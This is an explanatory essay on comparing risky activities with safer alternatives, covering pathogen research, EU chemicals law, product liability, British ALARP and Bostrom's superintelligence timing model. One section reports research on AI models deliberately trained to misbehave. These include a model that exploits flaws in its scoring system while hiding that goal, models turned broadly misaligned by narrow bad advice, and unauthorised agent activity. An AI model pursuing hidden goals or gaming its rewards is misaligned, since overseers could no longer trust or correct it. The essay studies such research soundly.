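Evans uses invented numbers to show what is lost by ignoring such research. One experiment has a 90% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 1 billion. In expectation, it saves 9 million people and kills 100,000, for a net gain of 8.9 million lives. A second experiment has the same probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million. In expectation, it saves 8.91 million people and kills 1,000,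 for a net gain of 8.909 million lives.

The first experiment easily passes the net-benefit test. It also passes the strict version of the alternatives test, because the second would save slightly fewer people. It fails the trade-off version, because it saves 90,000 more people than the second in expectation but kills 99,000 more. The words "equally efficacious" commit officials to something like the strict version, so they would have to approve the first experiment even if the second would answer the same question.

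Supporters of the narrow wording can say that scientists should be free to choose their own questions. Evans replies that funders already decide which questions to pay for, and that society limits scientists' freedom when research endangers other people. He adds that supporters nearly always defend the experiments as useful for vaccines and surveillance. Supporters who make that defense cannot easily object when somebody asks whether other research would provide the same benefits.

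As a compromise, the government's scientific advisers had suggested in 2016 looking for methods that could provide "the same or very similar information". Evans points out that what counts as similar depends on what the information is for. The 2011 experiments identified exact mutations in particular strains, and there may be no good substitute for such experiments if the goal is to look for those mutations in nature. But a broad comparison of many strains might reveal more about which mutations are likely to arise in wild viruses.

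The wider wording has problems too. A universal vaccine was still in trials when Lipsitch and Galvani wrote in 2014, so it would have been a mistake to treat that uncertain research project as an available substitute. Officials could compare the two projects' chances of success, but virologists who review virology proposals may know little about making vaccines.

If the safer research is already going on, as Fouchier said, stopping his experiments would not produce more of it unless their funding moved to it. Without that shift, the fair comparison is between the safer research alone and the safer research plus his experiments. Lipsitch and Galvani accept this comparison, asking what risky experiments add to the benefits of safer ones. Any unique benefit counts in favour of the risky experiments, but it has to be worth all of the added risk.

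The wording could also become too broad. If the benefit is simply "lives saved", a virologist's experiment would have to compete with measles vaccination, much as Oberman's view of necessity would require. Evans avoids this by comparing an experiment only with research that has independent scientific merit and promotes the same aims. Selgelid asks whether less risky research would be "equally beneficial", but he treats the answer as one of eight considerations, not as a condition that every experiment must meet.

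### From case-by-case review to a ban

In 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled smallpox, anthrax and H5N1, the US government stopped funding the most worrying gain-of-function experiments. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the revised HHS rules took effect. Few projects went through the new process. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, published by the HHS office for emergency preparedness (ASPR), describes four. HHS received two influenza projects for review in 2018, and its reviewers concluded that no less risky method could address the same question equally well. They approved both after recommending changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits.

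The reviewers rejected the dangerous parts of the other two projects, which they received in 2019 and 2024. ASPR does not say whether a safer alternative influenced these decisions, so they do not show that Evans was wrong about the wording. In the 2019 case, the funding agency had the dangerous experiments removed and paid for the rest, which shows that officials can sometimes separate a risky part from a larger project. Outsiders have had trouble judging such decisions, and Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that HHS does not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

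President Donald Trump then moved policy towards a ban. His executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern such as China. It also called for a suspension of federally funded research of this kind until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days but took more than a year. The new policy, dated 20 July 2026 and released eight days later, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home and abroad, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). It replaces the earlier federal rules, including those with the wording that Evans criticised. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic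 of the research, reads the policy as forbidding experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

The ban covers work with any biological agent if the work aims at or risks certain outcomes, such as making the agent easier to transmit, and the results could seriously harm society. A lack of alternatives no longer matters for this research, so a scientist who could prove that an experiment was the only way to develop a vaccine would still not get federal money for it. The rule could be sensible if reviewers are bad at judging individual cases, or if the risks nearly always exceed the benefits. But if Gryphon Scientific was right about the nine influenza goals, the ban may prevent some benefits that no other research can provide.

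Borderline projects are still judged case by case. Mondaq reports that "potential" cases may receive money after an analysis of risks and benefits, a plan to reduce the risks and a review by an independent body. Agencies had up to 120 days to explain how they would apply the policy. If their guidance asks reviewers to consider safer alternatives, the agencies will have to choose between the two wordings again.

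### AI models trained to misbehave

AI researchers also create dangerous things to study them. They sometimes call a model trained to misbehave a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use in experiments. Other researchers train a model to be as useful as possible to criminals, to find out how much harm criminals could do with it.

OpenAI did the second of these before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so tests of the original version might understate the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both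 fields. The retrained model may have been slightly better at biology than other models with published weights. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Researchers can't fully find out how dangerous an attacker could make this particular model without trying it themselves. They could remove only the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, without teaching it anything new, but they would then learn only what an attacker who made little effort could do. So under the HHS wording, the main alternatives are precautions, such as keeping the altered model on secure computers and deleting it afterwards.

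Under Lipsitch and Galvani's wording, we would ask what the experiment is for. If the aim is to protect the public from a dangerous release, OpenAI could have achieved it by keeping the weights private and letting customers use the model on its own computers. It would then not have needed to find out what strangers could do with the weights. But people who wanted to run or adapt the model themselves could not have done so, so the case for the experiment depends partly on the case for publishing the weights.

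The experiment's risk also depends on whether OpenAI publishes the weights. Once it does, a skilled attacker can do similar training, so the company's altered copy adds little danger. If the company had decided not to publish, the copy would have been a new danger, though one it could delete. A virus can infect the person who handles it and then spread by itself, whereas a model on a secure computer mostly threatens the public if somebody steals it or if it can act outside the computer.

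Anthropic's experiment was of the first kind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal that it would not reveal. The model had learned about supposed flaws in the automated scoring system used in its training and tried to exploit them to get high scores. Four teams that did not know the goal then tried to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The researchers wanted to test whether such audits work, which is hard to do without knowing what an audit should find.

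This question also requires a model with a hidden goal, but the goal need not be harmful. One of the flaws in Anthropic's experiment was that the scoring system supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. A hidden goal of sabotaging the company's research might have made the test more realistic, but also much more dangerous. Choosing a silly goal reduces the danger, much as using a weakened virus does in a pathogen experiment.

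Researchers who want to get better at detecting misbehaviour in general have more options. They can study misbehaviour that nobody intended, such as the unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents. (Lipsitch and Galvani likewise saw no need for extra scrutiny of research that isolates and describes natural viruses.) Researchers can also use small models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad advice in one area, such as medicine, and the models began to behave badly in unrelated conversations too. This happened even in models with half a billion parameters, which are far too small to be of much use to a criminal.

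Both alternatives have weaknesses like those in the influenza dispute. Kawaoka's complaint about seasonal viruses applies to small models, which may not behave like the most capable ones. Unintended misbehaviour is realistic, but researchers who search a model and find nothing cannot tell whether they missed something. Deliberately training a model to misbehave solves that problem but creates another, similar to epistasis. A goal that researchers trained into a model may be easier to find than one that developed by accident, so an audit that succeeds in the experiment could miss an accidental goal.

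A developer can often deal with these weaknesses by starting with the safest experiment and moving to a riskier one only if an important question remains. If an auditing method cannot find a harmless goal in a small model, there is little reason to test it on a powerful model trained to commit sabotage. If the method finds the goal, the developer may have a good reason to try a larger model, but not yet to give that model a dangerous goal or access to the internet. Evans recommends that funders pay for research that sorts pathogen experiments into low, medium and high risk and identifies when each is justified. AI developers could do the same for the models they train to misbehave, so that each team would not have to work out the alternatives from scratch.

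## Laws that ask whether a safer option exists

Rules on research funding cover only work that governments pay for. Some laws also apply a form of the alternatives test to commercial products, and they must specify who has to prove that a safer option exists, or that none does. European chemicals law puts this burden on the company that wants to use a dangerous substance. American product liability law usually puts it on the injured person. British safety law requires a company to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

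### Dangerous chemicals in the European Union

REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, lets companies sell most substances without prior approval once they have registered them. As European Law Blog's *Same Substance, Different Rules* explains, companies need authorisation only for listed "substances of very high concern", such as some that cause cancer. After a listed substance's "sunset date", nobody may sell or use it without authorisation.

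Under REACH, an applicant can obtain permission by showing that it adequately controls the risk. If scientists can't establish a safe level of exposure, the applicant must instead pass both the net-benefit test and the alternatives test in Article 60(4). The social and economic benefits must outweigh the risk to health or the environment, and there must be no suitable alternative.

A dispute over two lead chromate pigments shows how this works when the evidence is incomplete. The pigments give bridges, machinery and road markings a bright, durable yellow or red, but they can cause cancer and harm reproduction. In 2013 the company DCC Maastricht applied to sell them for six uses. An expert committee concluded that no suitable alternative existed, although other paint producers reported that they and their customers already used safer pigments for the same purposes. In 2016 the European Commission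 authorised all six uses, on condition that buyers used the pigments only where nothing else performed well enough and submitted evidence about alternatives the following year.

Sweden challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The applicant must show that no suitable alternative exists, and the Commission may grant permission only if any remaining doubt is negligible. The Commission had granted permission first and asked for the evidence afterwards. It had limited the pigments to cases without an alternative, but this condition did not make the decision lawful because it only repeated what the law already required.

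The Commission also argued that it had treated any loss of performance as enough to rule out an alternative. The court replied that such a rule would be unlawful, because it would prevent companies from replacing dangerous substances. So EU law rejects the strict version of the alternatives test, under which a safer option must be at least as good in every respect. Under the American rule on pathogen research, by contrast, a safer method counted as an alternative only if it was "equally efficacious."

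A weaker substitute can still count as an alternative. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022), an applicant that wants to rule one out should show that it and its customers could not cope with the loss of performance with reasonable extra effort. The substitute must also be available in practice. Under the Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a product still in research and development does not count, even at an advanced stage. A universal influenza vaccine still in trials would have failed this condition.

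The alternative must also be safer, which can be hard to establish. Manufacturers replaced bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that can disrupt hormones, with bisphenols S and F. Studies have since found that the replacements may have similar hormonal effects, according to European Law Blog.

In 2022 the Commission refused permission for the four remaining uses. It noted that other companies sold substitutes and that some countries had given up the pigments decades earlier. The applicant had not shown that suitable substitutes were lacking, so the Commission did not have to prove that a particular one would work for every bridge or machine. It also did not weigh the benefits against the risks, because failing one condition was enough for refusal.

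Under REACH, an applicant that cannot yet use the suitable alternatives on the market may still get permission if the benefits outweigh the risks and it submits a *substitution plan* with a timetable for switching. An AI developer under a similar rule might get temporary permission for full release while it built the systems needed to vet users.

The pigments stayed on the market during the case because a company that applies in time may keep selling until the Commission decides. Annulling the 2016 permission would therefore have removed its limits on sales without stopping them, so the Court of Justice kept those limits in force until a new decision. Four uses remained legal for almost seven years after the sunset date. An alternatives test can still favour a company that bears the burden of proof if the company may keep selling while officials examine the evidence.

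The same thing has happened with chromium trioxide, which companies use to plate metal. The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains that after the court annulled part of an authorisation, companies could keep using the substance while they waited for a new decision, and from April 2024 they no longer had to meet the old safety conditions. The judgment also requires applicants to describe each use precisely and to justify the level of performance they say they need. Twelve other pending applications did not meet these requirements, mostly because they did not adequately justify the level of performance.

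Article 60(4) still applies. A European Commission (2026) notice records a partial authorisation for chromium trioxide that February. The Commission has dropped its planned legislative revision of REACH for its current term and will make smaller changes through secondary rules, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). Changes to the authorisation procedure appear to be no longer under consideration, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

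Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy, reports that applications for authorisation to use chromium trioxide and related substances overwhelmed the EU's scientific committees. The European Commission wants to replace case-by-case authorisation with a general restriction on these substances, except lead chromates, and expects to adopt it no earlier than the end of 2027.

### Defective designs in the United States

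American product liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. If the injured person claims that the product's design was defective, courts in many states consider whether the maker could have used a *reasonable alternative design*. The best-known statement of this rule is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

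Suppose a saw without a blade guard injures a carpenter, and she sues the maker. She would propose a saw with a guard as the safer alternative and call an engineer to testify that the maker could have fitted one when it sold the saw, though the engineer need not build a prototype. She also has to show that the guard would have prevented or reduced her injury and that it was worth its cost. If one saw in 10,000 causes a $1 million injury, and the guard would prevent all of these injuries, it saves an average of $100 per saw. A $20 guard therefore looks reasonable, but a $300 guard does not. If the guard also makes the blade jam, causing other injuries that cost an average of $90 per saw, it saves only $10 and is no longer worth $20.

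The alternative must leave the buyer with much the same product. A Texas statute requires a safer design that would not substantially impair the product's usefulness and was economically and technologically feasible at the time. In 1974, a federal appeals court refused to compare a Volkswagen minibus's crash protection with an ordinary car's because the two vehicles served different purposes.

A claimant who cannot prove that a safer alternative existed normally loses, even if the product badly injured her. The Restatement allows for an exception when a product's design is so dangerous and has so little use that nobody should sell it, such as an exploding toy cigar. A general-purpose AI model would seldom qualify because it has many legitimate uses.

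Some large states do not follow this rule. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that claimants need not prove an alternative, though they may offer one as evidence. In California, a claimant can show that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. That weighing includes whether a safer design was feasible, which is the point claimants elsewhere find hardest to prove.

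These differences matter for lawsuits about chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

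In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They argue that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about methods of suicide, and point out that OpenAI already made it refuse requests for copyrighted material. A company that has built a safeguard for one purpose will find it hard to claim that a similar one was impossible for another. It can still argue that the new safeguard would have worked badly, for instance by cutting off users who wanted help.

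Proving that a safer alternative existed is much harder when the complaint is about the model itself. A claimant might argue that different training would have prevented a harmful answer, but she would need experts with access to the model to show this, and the retrained model might behave worse in other ways. Claimants are therefore likely to focus on features around the model, such as age checks, filters and warnings, but changing these may not reduce the gravest risks.

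The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would remove most doubt about whether software counts as a product. Individuals, states and the federal government could sue developers. To prove a design defect, a claimant would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have become law.

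A developer also gains little protection by showing that its rivals used no better safeguards. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver aboard, although tugboats commonly had none. The court compared the low cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. This was a negligence case, so the court judged the owner's care rather than whether a product was defective, but in both kinds of case courts consider whether an affordable precaution was available. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary AI safety standards could help courts decide what was reasonable.

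A more basic limit of liability is that people usually cannot sue over a risk that has not yet harmed them, so they have no claim merely because a company trained a model that thieves might steal. If catastrophic harm follows, the company may not have enough money to pay for it.

### Reducing risk further in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". This requirement is the source of the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule described earlier and its gross disproportion standard. In a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, the Court of Appeal said that the sacrifice an employer weighs against a risk includes time and trouble as well as money.

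Suppose a company offers an AI model with an expected harm of £10 million a year and applies this rule. It considers three safeguards, adding each to the ones before it:

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Cost per £1 of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | £1 million | £6 million | £0.17 |
| Identity checks | £4 million | £2 million | £2 |
| Human review of every answer | £15 million | £1 million | £15 |

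An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favour only the filter. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it is more than three times the gain, the company must add identity checks but may omit human review. British law sets no fixed figure. Evidence to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is. Even with a factor of 10, the company could omit human review.

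The company must assess each safeguard separately. Identity checks and human review together cost £19 million and prevent £3 million of harm, or more than £6 for every £1 of harm prevented. If the company assessed them only as a pair, it could reject both at a factor of 3 and avoid paying for the identity checks.

The table does not include the model's total benefits. The company must buy the same safeguards whether the model brings £20 million or £2 billion a year, as long as they leave those benefits intact. Under this rule, a company cannot use a product's value to justify a danger it could avoid. But the rule can leave a large risk in place if every way of reducing it is very expensive. British regulators therefore treat some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. For members of the public, the suggested limit is a one in 10,000 chance of death each year.

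Writers on AI have started to borrow from this tradition by using the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on tests of a finished model. Engineers judge the safety of an aircraft engine by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its test results. By the same reasoning, a developer should consider before training whether to leave information about weapons out of the training data, and try to eliminate a hazard before settling for reducing it.

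Feakins and colleagues discuss ALARP only briefly, in response to a problem with extreme risks. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the harm seems infinitely severe, which would make any release unacceptable. They suggest that a company might release the model anyway if the measures needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

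This does not solve the problem as they state it. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no finite cost can be disproportionate. Putting a finite value on the harm avoids this, but the rule is still very demanding. At £2 million per life, a safeguard that reduced the probability of eight billion deaths by one in a million would be worth £16 billion, even before the law's extra weight for safety. A developer that relied on ALARP for catastrophic risks would have to show either that it had already taken some extremely expensive precautions or that the remaining ones would do almost nothing.

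### When nobody can prove the answer

The three laws can reach different results on the same evidence:

| Law | When the question arises | Who must prove what | If they fail to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | Before permission is granted | The applicant: no suitable alternative exists | The Commission refuses permission |
| US states that require an alternative design | After an injury | The injured person: a reasonable alternative existed | The claim fails |
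| British safety law | Whenever people are exposed to the risk | The company: doing more was not reasonably practicable | A court can convict the company |

In a British prosecution under the 1974 Act, prosecutors must first prove that the company exposed people to a risk. The company must then show, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more.

Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% chance that a restricted version of an AI model would have been a feasible and good enough substitute for full release. An American claimant would lose, because she has to show that this is more likely than not. A British company would escape conviction, because it is 60% likely that the substitute would not have done. Under a rule like REACH, the developer would not get permission, because a 40% doubt is far from negligible. If the chance were 60%, the developer would lose under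 all three. (This simplifies matters, since the laws do not ask exactly the same question.)

The American and British rules often agree when there is good evidence about the alternative. They differ most when nobody has looked for one, because the claimant then loses under the American rules, while the company loses under the British ones. Usually only the developer can test a restricted version before release. A claimant can demand the developer's internal documents during a lawsuit, but they will not include results from tests the developer never ran. Putting the burden of proof on claimants may also discourage such tests, since a promising result for the restricted version could later help somebody sue.

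A rule like REACH would be the hardest for a developer of general-purpose models to satisfy. The Commission tells applicants to avoid vague descriptions of use such as "various items", and "general assistant" is about as vague. The developer would have to divide its model's uses into groups, such as drug design, programming and tutoring, and show for each group that no safer model would be adequate. If an older, less capable model could tutor well enough, the developer might get permission for drug design but not for tutoring. Showing that users prefer the newer model would not be enough, because the Commission expects robust evidence that customers cannot accept a weaker substitute.

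British law would require less information about other products and more about the developer's own precautions. The developer would have to list the safeguards it could add, from the choice of training data to the vetting of users, and adopt each one whose cost was not grossly disproportionate. It would seldom have to explain why it was building a frontier model. American law would require nothing in advance, but a careful developer would try to predict which affordable safeguard a future claimant might say it had left out.

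Lazar's definition of necessity leaves open whether someone who imposes a harm must first look for a less harmful option. Under REACH, applicants must look, because each has to submit an analysis of alternatives. A British company that has not looked will struggle to prove that it could not have done more.

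## Building superintelligence now, later or never

Legislators wrote none of these laws for a technology that might kill everyone or let people live for centuries. Some researchers think *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could do either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people should want somebody to launch it. He first compares launching it now with never launching it, which is a net-benefit test. He then adds the option of launching it later, when it would be safer, which makes the comparison a form of the alternatives test.

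Bostrom does not define superintelligence precisely, because he thinks his argument does not depend on the exact threshold. In the paper, he takes a *person-affecting* view, by which he means that he considers the interests of people who already exist but not of anyone who might be born later.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery than playing Russian roulette, the comparison several writers have made. Someone who refuses to play roulette walks away safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation may have only months to live. Bostrom argues that humanity is in the patient's position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. If he is right, never building superintelligence is a dangerous alternative too. But the patient might still be better off waiting for a more skilful surgeon, so the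 comparison does not settle when to build superintelligence.

### The launch-or-never rule

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability *p*. If the launch succeeds, people can expect to live another 1,400 years on average, and if nobody ever launches it, they can expect another 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40.

Launching gives people more years on average than not launching whenever the risk *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people get an average of 42 more years if we launch, slightly more than the 40 they would get otherwise.

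Bostrom gets the figure of 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. This is crude, because people who reach 30 have survived childhood and will on average live past 73. But the error hardly affects the rule. If people could expect 50 more years, the highest acceptable risk would still be 96.4%.

The figure of 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. If medicine could keep everybody's death rate at 0.07% a year, the average person would live for another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. A rate of 0.08% gives 1,250 years and a limit on risk of 96.8%, while 0.05% gives 2,000 years and a limit of 98%.

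A more serious doubt is whether superintelligence would end ageing at all. The rule treats this as certain once the launch has gone well, though Bostrom calls his figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of ending ageing, and otherwise left life expectancy at 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. With a 1% chance, the limit would be 25%. In a case Bostrom works out where people gain only 20 years, the limit is 33%, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

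The rule also treats death as the worst possible result. Suppose there were a 1% chance that people would instead live for 1,400 years in such misery that each year counted as minus one. That would subtract 14 years from the average, so a launch with a 97% risk of death would no longer be worthwhile.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, even on very pessimistic assumptions about the risk. He calls this clear in the version on his website, but in a version on an online forum he calls it only plausible, which is easier to defend.

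### What a year of delay costs and gains

The timing model starts from the same figures. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, so each year of delay costs the lives of 2.5% of the people still waiting. In return, safety research reduces the risk of the launch by a fixed percentage each year. Life expectancy is then the sum of two parts:

- the years that people live on average while they wait
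- the share of people still alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. During the first year 2.5% of people die, but the risk drops from 50% to 45%, which raises the chance of success by a tenth. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. Each further year reduces the risk by less, because 10% of a smaller number is smaller, while people go on dying at the same rate. Bostrom's formula puts the best launch date just over nine years away:

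| Launch date | People still alive | Risk at launch | Average life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
| In 5 years | 88% | 30% | 875 years |
| In 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 years |
| In 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 years |
| In 30 years | 47% | 2% | 668 years |
| Never | – | – | 40 years |

An immediate launch beats never launching by 660 years, so it passes the net-benefit test. But it is 210 years worse than waiting until the best date, and it adds 31 percentage points of extinction risk. A developer that compared launching now only with never launching would miss this. On these figures, waiting 30 years is worse than launching today.

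Delay does not benefit everyone, because about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the best launch date. An immediate launch therefore passes the strict version of the alternatives test, which rules out an option only if another gives at least the same benefit. It fails the trade-off version, because saving people from ordinary causes of death does not make up for the extra risk.

Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. In the same example, someone with an average of five years left to live would do best with an immediate launch, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait much longer. He also thinks that poor or miserable people have less to lose, and that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off would therefore bring the best date forward. The result changes if we think that people gain little from living past 70, since the young would then have the most to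 lose. Bostrom rejects this view because old age would no longer bring illness and decline.

The death rate of 2.5% is much too high for the near future. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people die old. With a constant rate of 0.8%, the best wait under his formula would be about 20 years in this example, until the risk was 6%. The right answer is probably between nine and 20 years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. This correction doesn't change the launch-or-never rule, but it makes a long delay look considerably better.

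### Discounting and risk aversion

The launch-or-never rule's 97% limit on risk depends heavily on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. Many economists discount future benefits, and Bostrom tries a rate of 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as never launching, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk the rule allows falls from 97% to 44%.

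Discounting the future usually favours a later launch because it makes the possible gains count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts for almost as much as before. But if life after the launch would be far better, impatience to enjoy it can favour launching earlier.

Bostrom also considers risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He models this by assuming that extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many. Under his main setting, ten times as many good years are only about 5.5 times as valuable.

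The best waiting times for some of his settings are below. Each column after the first result keeps the earlier changes and adds another:

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | No adjustment | 3% discount | Life also twice as good | Risk aversion too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
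| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 0% | Launch now | Never | Never | Never |

A short wait is enough if safety research progresses quickly, but if it progresses very slowly, waiting may reduce the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. In the model without adjustments, it is therefore best to launch immediately at a 50% risk if the risk falls by only 1% a year. With a 3% discount rate, it is best to wait 29 years. Reasonable people dispute the discount rate, and advice about whether to accept a 50% chance of extinction should not be this sensitive to it, so the exact dates deserve little trust.

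The results vary less when the risk falls by 10% a year or more. Even then, with all three adjustments, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still 20.6% on the recommended launch date.

### Pausing once the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects this research to speed up once researchers have a working system to test, then slow down after they solve the easier problems. He therefore models a period before such a system exists and a deliberate pause afterwards.

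In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, and then 5% again. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system is ready, until the rate drops back to 5%, and then launch with a risk of about 20%.

If people could also speed up development, the best strategy in the model would be to skip the five years and then take the same pause. The launch would come five years sooner, at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, the only harm from haste is the loss of the safety research that people would have done in those five years. A company in a hurry might also hire careless staff or neglect its security, which the model can't represent.

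A late pause has its own dangers, because the finished system would carry the risks that METR found in unreleased models. Bostrom does not model these dangers separately, but he considers a world in which the general death rate doubles once the system exists. If the risk starts at 20% in the same scenario, this doubling shortens the best pause from about nine months to less than four.

Bostrom's model suggests that Anthropic would learn more from a pause after training than from the one it took before training, but some precautions, such as its work on securing the weights, had to come earlier.

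During a pause, developers can run tests and use the results to decide what to do, an option they give up if they fix the launch date in advance. Bostrom models tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. In the scenario above, if the developers don't know how dangerous the system is, such tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, good results let developers launch about two years earlier, at a slightly higher risk.

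A medical breakthrough could make a much longer pause worthwhile. If anti-ageing treatments reduced the death rate to one in 1,400 a year before anyone launched superintelligence, the best pause in the same scenario, with a starting risk of 80%, would rise from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and his main results assume that it never comes. That assumption favours an early launch, because ordinary medical research could also save people who would otherwise die during a delay.

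### Would the rule approve of killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *p* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Almost everyone would call it monstrous to kill 97% of people to give the other 3% another 1,400 years, but one reader of the paper pointed out that the rule would approve under this reading of *p*, because average life expectancy would be 42 years.

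A defender of the rule can reply that it only measures whether launching raises life expectancy, and that whether launching is permissible depends on other moral considerations. Deliberately killing billions of people is also worse than risking their deaths. And the killing leaves some people dead while others benefit, whereas everyone shares the same fate after Bostrom's gamble. Contractualists who judge complaints after the outcome is known would care about that difference.

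These replies explain why the two cases feel different, but they don't justify using the rule to decide what people may do. Someone could choose the victims by lottery, giving everyone the same chance of dying beforehand. The gamble is also worse than the massacre in one respect, because the massacre's 240 million survivors could rebuild, whereas nobody would survive a failed launch. The objection applies to the timing model too, since its best launch dates often carry a risk of around 20%, or 1.6 billion expected deaths.

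### What people want and whether they agreed

The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom's work, finds the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it measures people's well-being and largely leaves out what they want. He guesses that an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

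That is a guess, and people may not have thought hard about what centuries of good health would be like. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The result suggests that very old people still value extra time and are reluctant to trade away the time they have, as an early launch would require.

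Bostrom considers our concern for other people but thinks it roughly cancels out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Häggström replies that this argument covers only people alive today, and that many of us also care about future generations.

Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. This weakens the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would raise her life expectancy. He grants that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum.

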